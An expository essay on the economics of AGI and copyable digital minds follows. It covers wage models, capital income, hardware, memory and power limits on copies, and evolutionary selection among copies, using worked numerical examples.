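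Hanson calculated that computers might go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in only four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22 percent a year, and the human advantage is three times as large in the later jobs as in the earlier ones.

### How much automation it takes

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises over time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a human can.

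If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some work always remains for people. Wages may then rise forever if enough of the work is very complex, but otherwise they eventually collapse. If there is a maximum, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

Wages can also collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. Suppose that the economy's machines can do as much work as 400 million people, and that there are 100 million human workers. In Korinek and Suh's model the tasks complement one another, so it pays to spread effort evenly among them, and people would then cover a fifth of all tasks. As long as machines are able to do less than 80 percent of tasks, human labour is scarce and well paid. Beyond 80 percent, the tasks reserved for humans no longer need all 100 million workers.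 Some have to take jobs that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns for the same work. With K for the capacity of machines and L for the human workforce, the threshold works out at

K/(K + L)

Building more machines raises this threshold. With machines equal to 900 million workers, it would be 90 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, AI automates office work so fast that wages collapse, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and wages recover once investment catches up. In two others, full automation arrives after 20 years and after five years, and wages collapse while growth is about ten times as fast as in a business-as-usual scenario. The direction of these results is more certain than how far wages would fall, because we can't tell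 from today's data how much a human would produce compared with a machine once the two became interchangeable.

The effect of AI on wages depends on how much work still needs a person, whether economists count AI as labour or as a tool. Some critics object to counting it as labour because people buy and own it, and they argue that better tools have raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. An AI system that needs a manager should indeed raise the pay of managers, and many people might move from doing work to directing it. But if AI systems can also do the directing, they compete with the managers as well.

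*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend more on the cost of human verification than on the cost of automation, so people will be paid to set goals, check AI output and accept liability for mistakes. This would support wages as long as customers and courts refused to accept one AI system's checks of another's work. If AI systems became more reliable checkers than people, though, only legal liability would still require a human.

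### Whether anything else runs short

Even if machines can do every job, wages need not fall. As in Constant's argument about uploads, they fall only if something workers need grows more slowly than the number of workers.

Matthew Barnett argues that something will, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. At first it could be equipment, since building railways and factories takes much longer than adding computer hardware. In the long run it would be land, energy or some other resource that investment cannot increase. He writes output as

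Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

where W is land and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is then proportional to A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c. As an illustration, let a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and let the number of workers grow 100-fold with no change in technology.

| What grows along with the number of workers | Wage afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 percent |
| Capital | 63 percent |
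| Capital and land | 100 percent |

In the middle row, a 58 percent improvement in technology would return wages to their original level. Crowding has little effect on wages in this example because land has an exponent of only 0.1. Workers and capital would have to multiply ten-billion-fold to lower wages by 90 percent. The formula may understate the danger, because it keeps land's share of income fixed at a tenth. If other inputs could not easily replace land, that share would rise as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster.

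Barnett accepts that AI could speed up research enough to raise wages for many years after AGI arrives. But he expects wages to fall eventually because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which he considers physically absurd. This is a good argument that progress must slow at some point, but not that it will slow soon. Yet Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below human subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

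In Barnett's account, human wages could fall below subsistence because digital workers would set the floor for wages. If a digital worker uses less energy than a person to do the same job, the number of digital workers can keep growing even at a wage too low for a human to live on. Barnett imagines AI owners bidding up the price of land to run more computers, until a day's human work no longer buys a day's food.

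Wages could fall even without a scarce resource if investors stopped buying the equipment that people use. Suppose a fully automated farm yields a better return than a tractor with a driver. Investors will put their money into automated farms until the few remaining tractors earn as much. Farm workers then have fewer tractors and each produce less, although land is plentiful and the economy is growing. Better tools for human workers could prevent this, but only if they improved nearly as fast as the fully automated alternative.

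### Wages set by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and design, is valuable but does not hold growth back. As computing power increases, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though humans may still do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would waste computing power.

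A human worker's value then comes from the computing power that an employer saves by hiring one:

w = v · q

Here q is the amount of computing needed to do the worker's most demanding task, and v is what a unit of computing adds to output elsewhere. If replacing a worker takes ten chips, and each chip could add $5,000 a year in another use, the worker earns $50,000. Wages in supplementary work that AI doesn't do are lower still, because otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

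In Restrepo's model, wages eventually stop growing and settle at a constant level above zero. In Hanson's, they fall for as long as computers get cheaper. The models differ because Hanson's computers work together with factories and other capital that does not get cheaper as quickly, so each additional computer adds less to output than the one before. Restrepo's model has no such capital, so doubling the computing power doubles its contribution to output.

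He argues that wages as a whole cannot fall. Suppose a small group of workers withdraws to a zone without AGI and produces exactly as people did before. If nothing except labor is scarce, each worker there produces as much as the old wage, while the rest of the economy loses output equal to the new wage. A competitive economy already allocates workers so that no such move could raise total output, so the new wage must be at least as high as the old one.

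But the zone needs land, energy and materials, and the AI economy will bid for them too. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of such inputs. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise. Benzell and Fradkin discussed the same weakness. Benzell compared the zone to the old idea that anyone can make a living by cutting wood in the forest, which fails if a powerful AI system has taken the wood first. He still thought it about 70 percent likely that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today. Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could make workers worse off.

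Restrepo's result concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. If computing power limits automation, employers automate gradually and most people have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can cause a sudden loss. A worker whose skill is the only way to do some essential job may earn a large premium for years. That premium disappears at once when AI can do the last task that requires the skill.

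Labour's share of income falls towards zero in either case. Restrepo assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures, the brains of eight billion people have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. The model's ceiling on labour's share would therefore drop to one half only after computing power had grown at least 8,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the same framework to argue that human labour might remain important if computing power stopped growing before then, or if no amount of it could do some essential physical job.

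### Comparative advantage

Many economists would answer fears about AI with the principle of comparative advantage. Noah Smith makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on his blog, Noahpinion. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still hires one because his time is worth more spent on deals. Similarly, humans could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, since AI systems would be used for more valuable work.

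Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a decent wage. Suppose, for example, that an AI system can draft 20 contracts an hour or do research worth $1,000 an hour, while a person can draft one contract an hour. Using the AI for contracts means giving up the research, so each contract costs $50, and the person can charge up to that much. If AI systems become so numerous that the best remaining use of another hour of AI time is worth only $10, an AI contract costs 50 cents, and the person can earn no more than 50 cents an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in contracts in both cases, but can make a living from it only while AI time is scarce.

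Smith agrees that his conclusion depends on scarcity. When he reposted the essay, he explained that humans would keep good jobs if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. He now thinks the main economic danger is that AI could use up the land and energy that people need, and he recommends some limit on data centres.

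Restrepo shows why specialisation would not protect the most important human jobs. Suppose humans did all of some essential kind of work and AI did everything else. The amount of work done by AI would grow every year while the amount done by humans would not, so the human work would hold back the whole economy. Doing more of it would become more valuable until it was worth assigning AI to it as well.

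### Income from capital

People who own capital can gain even while wages fall. Hanson noted that if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income from it grows as fast as output.

Suppose a person earns $40,000 a year in wages and $2,000 from investments when Hanson's 45 percent growth begins. The wage halves every two years, and the investment income rises with output.

| Year | Wage | Income from capital | Total |
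|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $4,900 | $24,900 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $12,100 | $22,100 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $29,800 | $34,800 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $73,200 | $75,700 |
| 10 | $1,250 | $180,000 | $181,300 |

After ten years this person is more than four times as rich as at the start, but total income first falls by almost half and takes more than six years to recover. To keep a constant fraction of capital, the person must also reinvest as much of the income as other owners do, and so could not spend everything in the last column. Someone who sold the investments in year three to pay rent would miss nearly all of the gain.

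A worker with no investments would have only a wage to live on. In the past, even a person who had lost everything could usually earn a living, because someone with property gained from hiring them. If a digital worker can do the same job for less than the price of a person's food, employers would no longer gain from paying a person enough to live on, and workers without investments would depend on family, charity or the state.

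Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect few people to end up in this position. They agree that full automation would make wages collapse, but think it would also make most people far richer. Most families own something, such as a pension or a home, and in a much larger economy even a small holding could pay for a comfortable life. They expect governments to support the rest, since rich countries have spent a growing share of income on welfare for a century. They calculate that with a conservative tenfold increase in output, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

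*Life after work* uses Qatar as its model for this future. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, and citizens receive generous benefits. Humans would be the citizens and digital workers the migrants. This assumes that humans would keep the citizens' legal position, including control over property and the state. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power, which would make such benefits less certain. Barnett's earlier essay for Epoch AI also mentions that humans could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. *Life after work* limits its reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies, and most people live elsewhere. It was also written for Mechanize, a company with an interest in the question because it wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

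People's incomes would depend largely on what they own before wages fall. A home may be worth more if land becomes scarce, but an owner who lives in it receives no cash from it and might have to sell. Shares in companies that employ only people could lose their value. Hanson's constant fraction applies to someone who owns a little of everything, including the computers that run digital minds.

### Scenarios for 2030

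The models described so far mostly concern an economy in which machines can do all or nearly all work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, instead models the United States between 2026 and 2030. The AI company Anthropic has turned the model into an online tool. In the model, AI helps with or takes over a growing share of cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. People who lose these jobs have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time. The paper compares three scenarios, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the results.

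| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Labour's share of income in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 59.4 percent |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 56.1 percent |
| Extreme | 32.4 percent higher | 45.2 percent |

Workers receive about 60 percent of output today. In the extreme scenario, output reaches $44.4 trillion and workers receive about $20.1 trillion of it. Without AI, output would be about $33.5 trillion, and workers would receive the same $20.1 trillion at today's share. Nearly all of the extra $10.9 trillion goes to the owners of capital.

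Workers as a group receive about as much as they would have without AI, but it is divided very differently. Wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in all other jobs than they would have been. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of nearly 12 percent for the whole economy.

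These wages are far above a Malthusian level, mainly because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics. An office worker who loses a job can still become an electrician, and electricians earn more because cheaper design and planning lead to more construction. This is the same effect as in Hanson's case of work that only humans can do. The effect would disappear if robots could also do the electrician's job. Korinek and colleagues say they stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

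The model also includes computing power in a single stock of capital, so it cannot show wages falling with the price of chips. It leaves out how much people save, so it cannot show who would own the additional capital. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

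The use of AI has grown quickly, but it has so far had little visible effect on the labour market as a whole. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent both with effects that stay small and with the first years of the extreme scenario, since nearly all of the differences between their scenarios appear after 2027.

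## Chips, power and land as limits on the number of copies

Copying a trained model or a brain emulation costs almost nothing, since it only means duplicating a file. Running the copy takes electricity and a computer with enough memory to hold it. If the number of copies starts at a million and doubles every week, and the world has hardware for 100 million, the hardware is full in log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 weeks. From then on, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does.

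If the number of copies doubled every week, having ten times as much hardware would mean they ran out of chips only 3.3 weeks later. *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at that pace, copies that had gone from 50 million to 100 million in a week and then run out of chips would need another nine months to reach 200 million.

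AI companies could get a few quick doublings by taking hardware from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking over the rest would have given them three to five times as much, enough for about two more weeks of copying. Further growth would require building more hardware, and a new chip factory can take about three years to build, according to Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*, which covers research by Goldman Sachs.

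Spending more money can ease the hardware limit only for a while. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent. That share could double at most six more times before it exceeded the whole economy. If digital workers made the economy grow faster, hardware could grow faster too. Output doubles about every 18 months in the main example of Hanson's growth model, and every few weeks in his estimate for an em economy. Copies that double weekly would outpace even the faster of these rates.

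### Who gains from a shortage

The earlier calculation for contract lawyers assumed that anyone could rent hardware for $2 an hour. Suppose instead that there is only enough hardware to bring the number of lawyers to 100 times what it was at the start. In the square-root case, their work then sells for $5 an hour. A copy without hardware earns nothing, so it would pay even $4.99 for an hour of computing. Copies, or the firms that own them, outbid one another until the rent reaches $5. Each copy still earns only its running cost, which has risen to $5. The hardware owner receives $3 more than the cost of providing the hour, a surplus economists call a scarcity rent.

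Other trades compete for the same chips. If copies doing research can earn $20 an hour, no chip owner will rent to copied lawyers for less, so the copying of lawyers stops when their wage has fallen to $20 and there are 6.25 times as many as at the start. Human lawyers benefit from this scarcity of chips because they can charge $20 as well, but the copies gain nothing from it. Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage depends on the same scarcity.

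High rents encourage companies to build more chips. If they can build them freely, the rent falls back to $2 and the number of lawyers rises to 625 times the starting number. But they may first run short of something they cannot build, such as sites with enough electricity. In the last row below, there is only enough power for 400 times the starting number of lawyers.

| What limits the number of copies | Lawyers, as a multiple of the start | Pay per hour | Amount above $2, and who receives it |
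|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | $5.00 | $3.00, chip owners |
| Only the cost of building chips | 625 | $2.00 | Nothing |
| Power | 400 | $2.50 | $0.50, owners of sites with power |

The owners of those sites are in the same position as the landlords in the farming model. Once chips are plentiful, land, energy or some raw material could limit the number of copies instead. In every row of the table, the copies would earn only enough to cover their running cost.

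An AI developer can keep part of the rent if its model is better than the others. Suppose that the best model earns $5 an hour on a given chip and the second best earns $4. The owner of the second-best model will bid up to $4 an hour for the chip, so the owner of the best one can pay slightly more and keep almost $1. Once competitors catch up, that dollar goes to the chip owner. The economist David Ricardo explained the high rents of fertile farmland in much the same way two centuries ago.

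Chip designers currently seem to get a large part of the gain. According to Epoch AI, most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which earns relatively high profit margins on its processors. Some of that margin probably comes from better design or a lack of competitors, and would not disappear just because factories could make more chips.

### How many agents the hardware could run

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) running at once on frontier models, the most capable available. The estimate combines the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, with tests of how many requests a system can serve and figures for the hourly cost of an agent's work. With efficient open models, the same memory could support billions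 of agents. The number of possible copies therefore depends at least as much on the choice of model as on the supply of chips.

Memory matters so much because an agent has to keep the text it has already read available while it works. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, more than 85 percent of the text agents processed had been stored from earlier steps. Reusing stored text costs much less than processing it again, but the text takes up memory the whole time. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that a system can run out of memory while using only a small part of its processing power.

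Memory requirements limit how cheaply a copy could run at reduced speed, as Hanson expected retired ems to do. A copy running at a tenth of normal speed needs about a tenth of the processing, but it still occupies all of its memory unless the operator moves it to slower storage between steps.

The number of agents that AI chips can serve at once has recently grown faster than raw computing power, because of improvements in memory and other areas. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold and peak computing power 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's method, explains that the 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of how many agents each type of chip can serve. The model assumes that each agent has about 262,000 tokens of stored text (a token is a word or part of one) and adds about 1,000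 more with each request. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real system running Kimi K3, an open AI model, the system handled about half as much as predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the latest chip generation brought an eightfold gain per chip and the next should bring about 2.2-fold.

The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so 33 to 171 million agents would equal about 1 to 5 percent of them. But an agent can work 168 hours a week, so if each one matched a person's hourly output, they would do the work of about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. So far agents do not seem to match that output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

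Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform, about a thousandth of Epoch's lower estimate of 33 million, although many more agents must be running elsewhere. If those 30,000 doubled every week, they would reach the lower estimate in about 10 weeks and the upper estimate of 171 million in about 12 and a half, so a fivefold uncertainty about hardware makes little difference to how long unrestricted copying could last.

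### Shortages of memory and power

Use of AI agents can already grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If a use of AI started with a thousandth of the world's AI hardware and doubled every month, it would fill all of it in about 11 months, even if the hardware doubled every nine months. Such growth must slow down or displace other uses. But the reported figure covers one company's researchers over a short period, so it is a poor guide to overall demand.

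Memory chips are already scarce. The chipmaker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028 and customers to pay more than in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory makers are supplying AI data centres first, so people who buy ordinary computers are in effect bidding against AI agents. Micron profits from high prices, so it has some interest in predicting them, but Goldman Sachs also expects chip shortages to persist in the near term. It lists electricity and land as other possible constraints.

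Computing rents also show some signs of rising. In Finance.ua's *ИИ становится дешевле, но требует больше ресурсов*, Zach Pandl of the investment firm Grayscale cites a statement by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, that it had signed new contracts at higher prices. Prices would be expected to rise during a hardware shortage, but this is a single example from an investor who thinks owners of scarce computing resources will do well.

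The shortage may not last. Goldman Sachs has estimated that the number of tokens AI systems process will rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. If the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would catch up with demand, unless each token came to need more computing. But the forecast covers ordinary commercial use, and would be far too low if agents could replace whole workers.

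The wait for electricity can matter more than its price. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the continental United States. A chip that draws one kilowatt uses $876 worth of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would cost its owner another $876 a year, but if the chip could be rented out for $2 an hour, leaving it unplugged for a year would cost $17,520 in lost rent. Owners will therefore pay a great deal for power that is available soon, and a power shortage limits the number of copies long before it adds much to each copy's electricity bill.

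### The falling price of AI work

Hardware is scarce, but the price of having AI do a given task has fallen rapidly. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on their study, they took five tests of mathematics, science and games and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each point in time. They counted the full cost of an answer, including how many tokens the model used.

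OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a set of doctoral-level science questions in January 2025, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. AI prices fall fastest for new abilities, by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a score and 32 percent a quarter two years later.

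Other studies also find prices falling fast but differ on the rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) explains that estimates depend heavily on how a study holds quality constant. An index that follows the price of each existing model misses most of the saving from switching to a newer one. The paper finds that quality-adjusted prices per token fell about seven times as fast as such an index shows.

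These figures probably overstate how quickly the running cost of a useful copy has fallen. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears. Part of the decline may also come from shrinking profits. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new ability may earn a scarcity premium until competitors match it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the example of the developer that keeps an extra dollar only while its model is ahead.

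Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the fall in the price of AI work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes about a 1.3-fold fall per year to hardware and about a 3-fold fall per year to better algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chip run more copies, so the price can fall even while the chip's rent rises.

Better algorithms may relieve a chip shortage or make it worse, depending on how much more work customers want when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the running cost of the contract lawyers fell 13-fold, from $2 to about 15 cents an hour, and chips were available. In the square-root case, there would be 13² = 169 times as many lawyers. Each would need a thirteenth of the hardware, so together they would need 13 times as much. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, there would be only 3.6 times as many lawyers, and together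 they would need about a quarter of the original hardware.

### How long growth could postpone the limit

Copies could stay above subsistence as long as the resources available to run them grew faster than their number. Better algorithms count as growth here, because halving the hardware each copy needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in prices by 1.3 to remove the effect of cheaper chips leaves a factor of 10. Even if all of that were a real saving in computation, and hardware also grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of copies it could run would grow only 25-fold a year, doubling about every 11 weeks. Copies that can double every week would still catch up, though the cost of running each one would keep falling.

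Progress might speed up if many of the copies worked on making copies cheaper. But Epoch AI has argued that the difficulty of dividing up research, coordinating the work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. To keep incomes above subsistence, the copies' discoveries would have to keep pace with copying. The gains cannot continue forever, because each copy needs some minimum of matter and energy to run.

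The supply of energy would also run out within decades if its use doubled every year. Starting from an assumed 50 gigawatts, AI computers would use as much power as the Earth absorbs in sunlight, about 120,000 terawatts, after 21 years, and as much as the Sun's entire output after 53. Heat would become a problem on Earth well before the 21 years were up. If energy use instead doubled every 35 years, or grew about 2 percent a year, it would reach the same levels after roughly 740 and 1,850 years. Copies could then live comfortably for many centuries, provided their number grew no faster than the energy supply.

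Bostrom extends the argument to a civilisation that colonises space. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years the resources within reach lie inside a sphere whose radius is at most t light-years. If they are spread evenly, their quantity R grows no faster than the volume of the sphere:

R ∝ t³

The volume of space within reach grows as the cube of time, so it becomes eight times as large between years 100 and 200. Copies that double weekly could multiply eightfold in three weeks. After t years, the volume's yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A population that keeps growing at a constant rate, however small, grows exponentially and must eventually outgrow that volume.

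In practice, resources would probably grow more slowly. Ships would travel below the speed of light, and because our galaxy is a thin disc, the number of stars reached would grow roughly in proportion to t² once expansion exceeded the disc's thickness. More efficient computers would not change the conclusion unless efficiency could improve forever.

Bostrom's argument is strong as a claim about the very long run, but it doesn't establish when Malthusian conditions would return. It also depends on somebody continuing to make copies whenever there is room for them. If everyone slowed their copying as the expansion slowed, income per copy would not have to fall.

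### When copies would earn more than their running cost

Chips, power and land limit how many copies can run, but they don't stop copying before that limit is reached. Copies earn more than their running cost only if there are fewer of them than the hardware could profitably support, or if they own some of these scarce resources.

In the earlier example, there was enough hardware to run 100 times the starting number of lawyers. If there were only 50 times as many, each would earn about $7 an hour, and half of the hardware would have no lawyer to run. If that half had no better use, its owners would compete to rent it out, and the rent would fall to $2 or, for chips already built, even lower. At a rent of $2, the lawyers, or the firms that owned them, would keep the other $5. The limit on the number of lawyers, such as a law that restricts copying, would have to apply to all suppliers of equally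 good lawyers.

A copy that owned its hardware would also do better. If there were hardware for 100 times the starting number of copies and all of it were in use, such a copy would earn $5 an hour and owe no rent. But $3 of that would come from owning the hardware, since the copy could get the same $3 by renting it to another copy. A new copy would own nothing unless it received a share. If the copies split their property equally each time they doubled, each would have less than a thousandth of the original holding after ten doublings. Ownership would keep copies above subsistence only if owners limited how many descendants they shared their property with, or if the property grew as fast as the number of copies sharing it.

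Slow training could have the same effect for a while. If demand for a speciality and the hardware to serve it both doubled every nine months, but the number of competent copies could double only once a year, their wage would rise. Humans have been in roughly this position since the Industrial Revolution. For copies it would last only in jobs where each new worker needed its own training, because otherwise one trained worker could be copied thousands of times.

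## Which copies multiply

Once copies fill the available hardware, one type of mind can spread only by taking hardware from another. The calculations for contract lawyers treated every lawyer as equally productive and, in most cases, equally willing to work for $2 an hour. Real minds would differ in their skill, their need for rest and the pay they accept. The types that could pay for more hardware would become a larger share of the population, and over time this selection could change the typical copy.

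### Three conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, new individuals resemble the ones they come from, and some types leave more successors than others. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that none of these conditions refers to genes or living things. He applies them to AI systems, and they fit brain emulations at least as well.

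Copying makes inheritance nearly exact. A copy of an emulation starts with every value its original held, and Bostrom notes that its maker can check several times that the copy is identical before running it. A human child gets only half of each parent's genes and picks up many values outside the family. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. Some children leave such groups or want fewer children than their parents had. If none did, a group with families that large that began as 1 in 10,000 of an otherwise constant population would make up half of it after about six generations.

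Copying also shortens the generations. Let p₀ be a type's starting share of the population, p its share after n generations, and s its growth advantage per generation. Then

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · (1 + s)^n

Suppose a type starts as 1 in 10,000 of the population and grows 1 percent faster per generation than everyone else. It reaches half the population after about 926 generations, found by solving 1.01^n = 9,999 for the number of generations n.

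| Advantage per generation | Generations needed to reach half | Time at one generation a week | Time at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9,215 | 177 years | 230,000 years |
| 1 percent | 926 | 18 years | 23,000 years |
| 10 percent | 97 | 2 years | 2,400 years |
| 100 percent | 13 | 3 months | 330 years |

The starting share matters much less than the advantage. With a 1 percent advantage, a type that began as one in a billion would need 2,083 generations, only a little more than twice as many.

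Weekly generations are an assumption. When the hardware is full, a new copy can start only if another stops or more chips arrive, so the length of a generation depends on how long copies keep their hardware. If a typical copy kept its hardware for a year, the type with a 1 percent advantage would need 926 years. If employers started fresh copies every morning, as they could with Hanson's short-lived workers, they could switch to a better mind overnight.

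### Selection before and after wages fall

While wages are high, minds differ most in their willingness to be copied. Suppose that only one contract lawyer in 10,000 agrees to be copied, and that the number of her copies doubles every week while the others refuse. After 13 weeks, she and her copies are about as numerous as all the other contract lawyers combined. In less than 23 weeks, the total number of contract lawyers grows to 625 times what it was at the start, and she and her copies make up 99.8 percent of them. Hanson therefore expected the values of a few unusual people to become dominant almost at once.

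Productivity matters more as wages approach the running cost. Suppose every copy costs $2 an hour to run, but one produces 5 percent less per hour than the others and so earns 5 percent less.

| Standard hourly wage | Left over for a standard copy | Left over for the less productive copy |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $48.00 | $45.50 |
| $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.75 |
| $2.20 | $0.20 | $0.09 |
| $2.00 | $0.00 | −$0.10 |

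At $50, the less productive copy has 5 percent less to spend on new copies. At $2.20 it has 55 percent less, and at $2 it cannot pay for its own hardware and must stop running once its savings are gone. If d is the shortfall in productivity, w the wage and c the running cost, the fraction of the surplus that it loses is

d · w/(w − c)

The share of a copy's surplus income lost to a given shortfall in skill grows without limit as the wage falls towards the running cost. A habit that takes up 5 percent of a copy's working time has the same effect as a 5 percent shortfall in skill, unless it raises output in some other way. Rich societies can therefore contain many ways of living that would disappear at subsistence.

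### The traits Hanson predicted

Hanson expected selection to favour capable people who accept low pay. He measured pay per unit of work, not per hour, so a fast worker could charge less for a contract than a slow one and still earn more in a day.

He also expected the survivors to value life even when it was hard or short, since only people who did would agree to be copied to work for $2 an hour, though an outside observer might not call them happy.

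Hanson thought that of the "frills" uploads would lose, children might be the hardest to give up, although they would be a poor investment. Early technology probably could not create a baby's brain or model how it develops. Even once it could, a child would need years of upbringing, while a copied adult could start work immediately and might offer a new perspective at much lower cost.

Hanson's fourth prediction is that families of copies that tolerate deletion would take profitable risks that others declined. Suppose that starting a copy on a risky venture costs $10,000 and has a one in ten chance of returning $200,000. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. A family that tries 100 such ventures spends $1 million and can expect to get back $2 million, but about 90 of its members will be deleted. Many people would refuse because they would regard each deletion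 as a death. Hanson compared the more tolerant attitude to that of someone who drank too much at a party and forgot the evening, since a deleted copy loses only what has happened since it split from the others. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, went further and argued that selection would favour self-sacrificing superorganisms.

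A family that is relaxed about losing members still has to be careful with its total wealth. Suppose it can bet repeatedly on ventures that double the stake 60 percent of the time and lose it otherwise. If it bets everything each time, its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6 percent. If it bets a fifth of its wealth each time, its wealth grows by about 2 percent a round in the long run, the best rate any fixed fraction can achieve. A person who valued each doubling of wealth equally, a preference economists call logarithmic utility, would also bet a fifth. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, cites work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showing that asexual reproduction selects for investors of this kind. Such investors are also extremely patient and hold beliefs as close to the truth as possible. Hanson contrasts them with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate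 science fiction.

A family that copied itself for company could outnumber a more frugal family for years before falling behind. Suppose two families start with the same wealth. One makes only copies that pay for themselves, and its wealth grows by 20 percent a year. The other runs twice as many copies for each dollar it owns, which lowers its growth to 15 percent. The second family starts with twice as many members, but the first overtakes it after about 16 years and has four times as many after 50. This result depends on families keeping and reinvesting their earnings. If a pirate or a charity paid for the additional copies, a family could stay large without earning anything.

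### Hansson and Stuart's model

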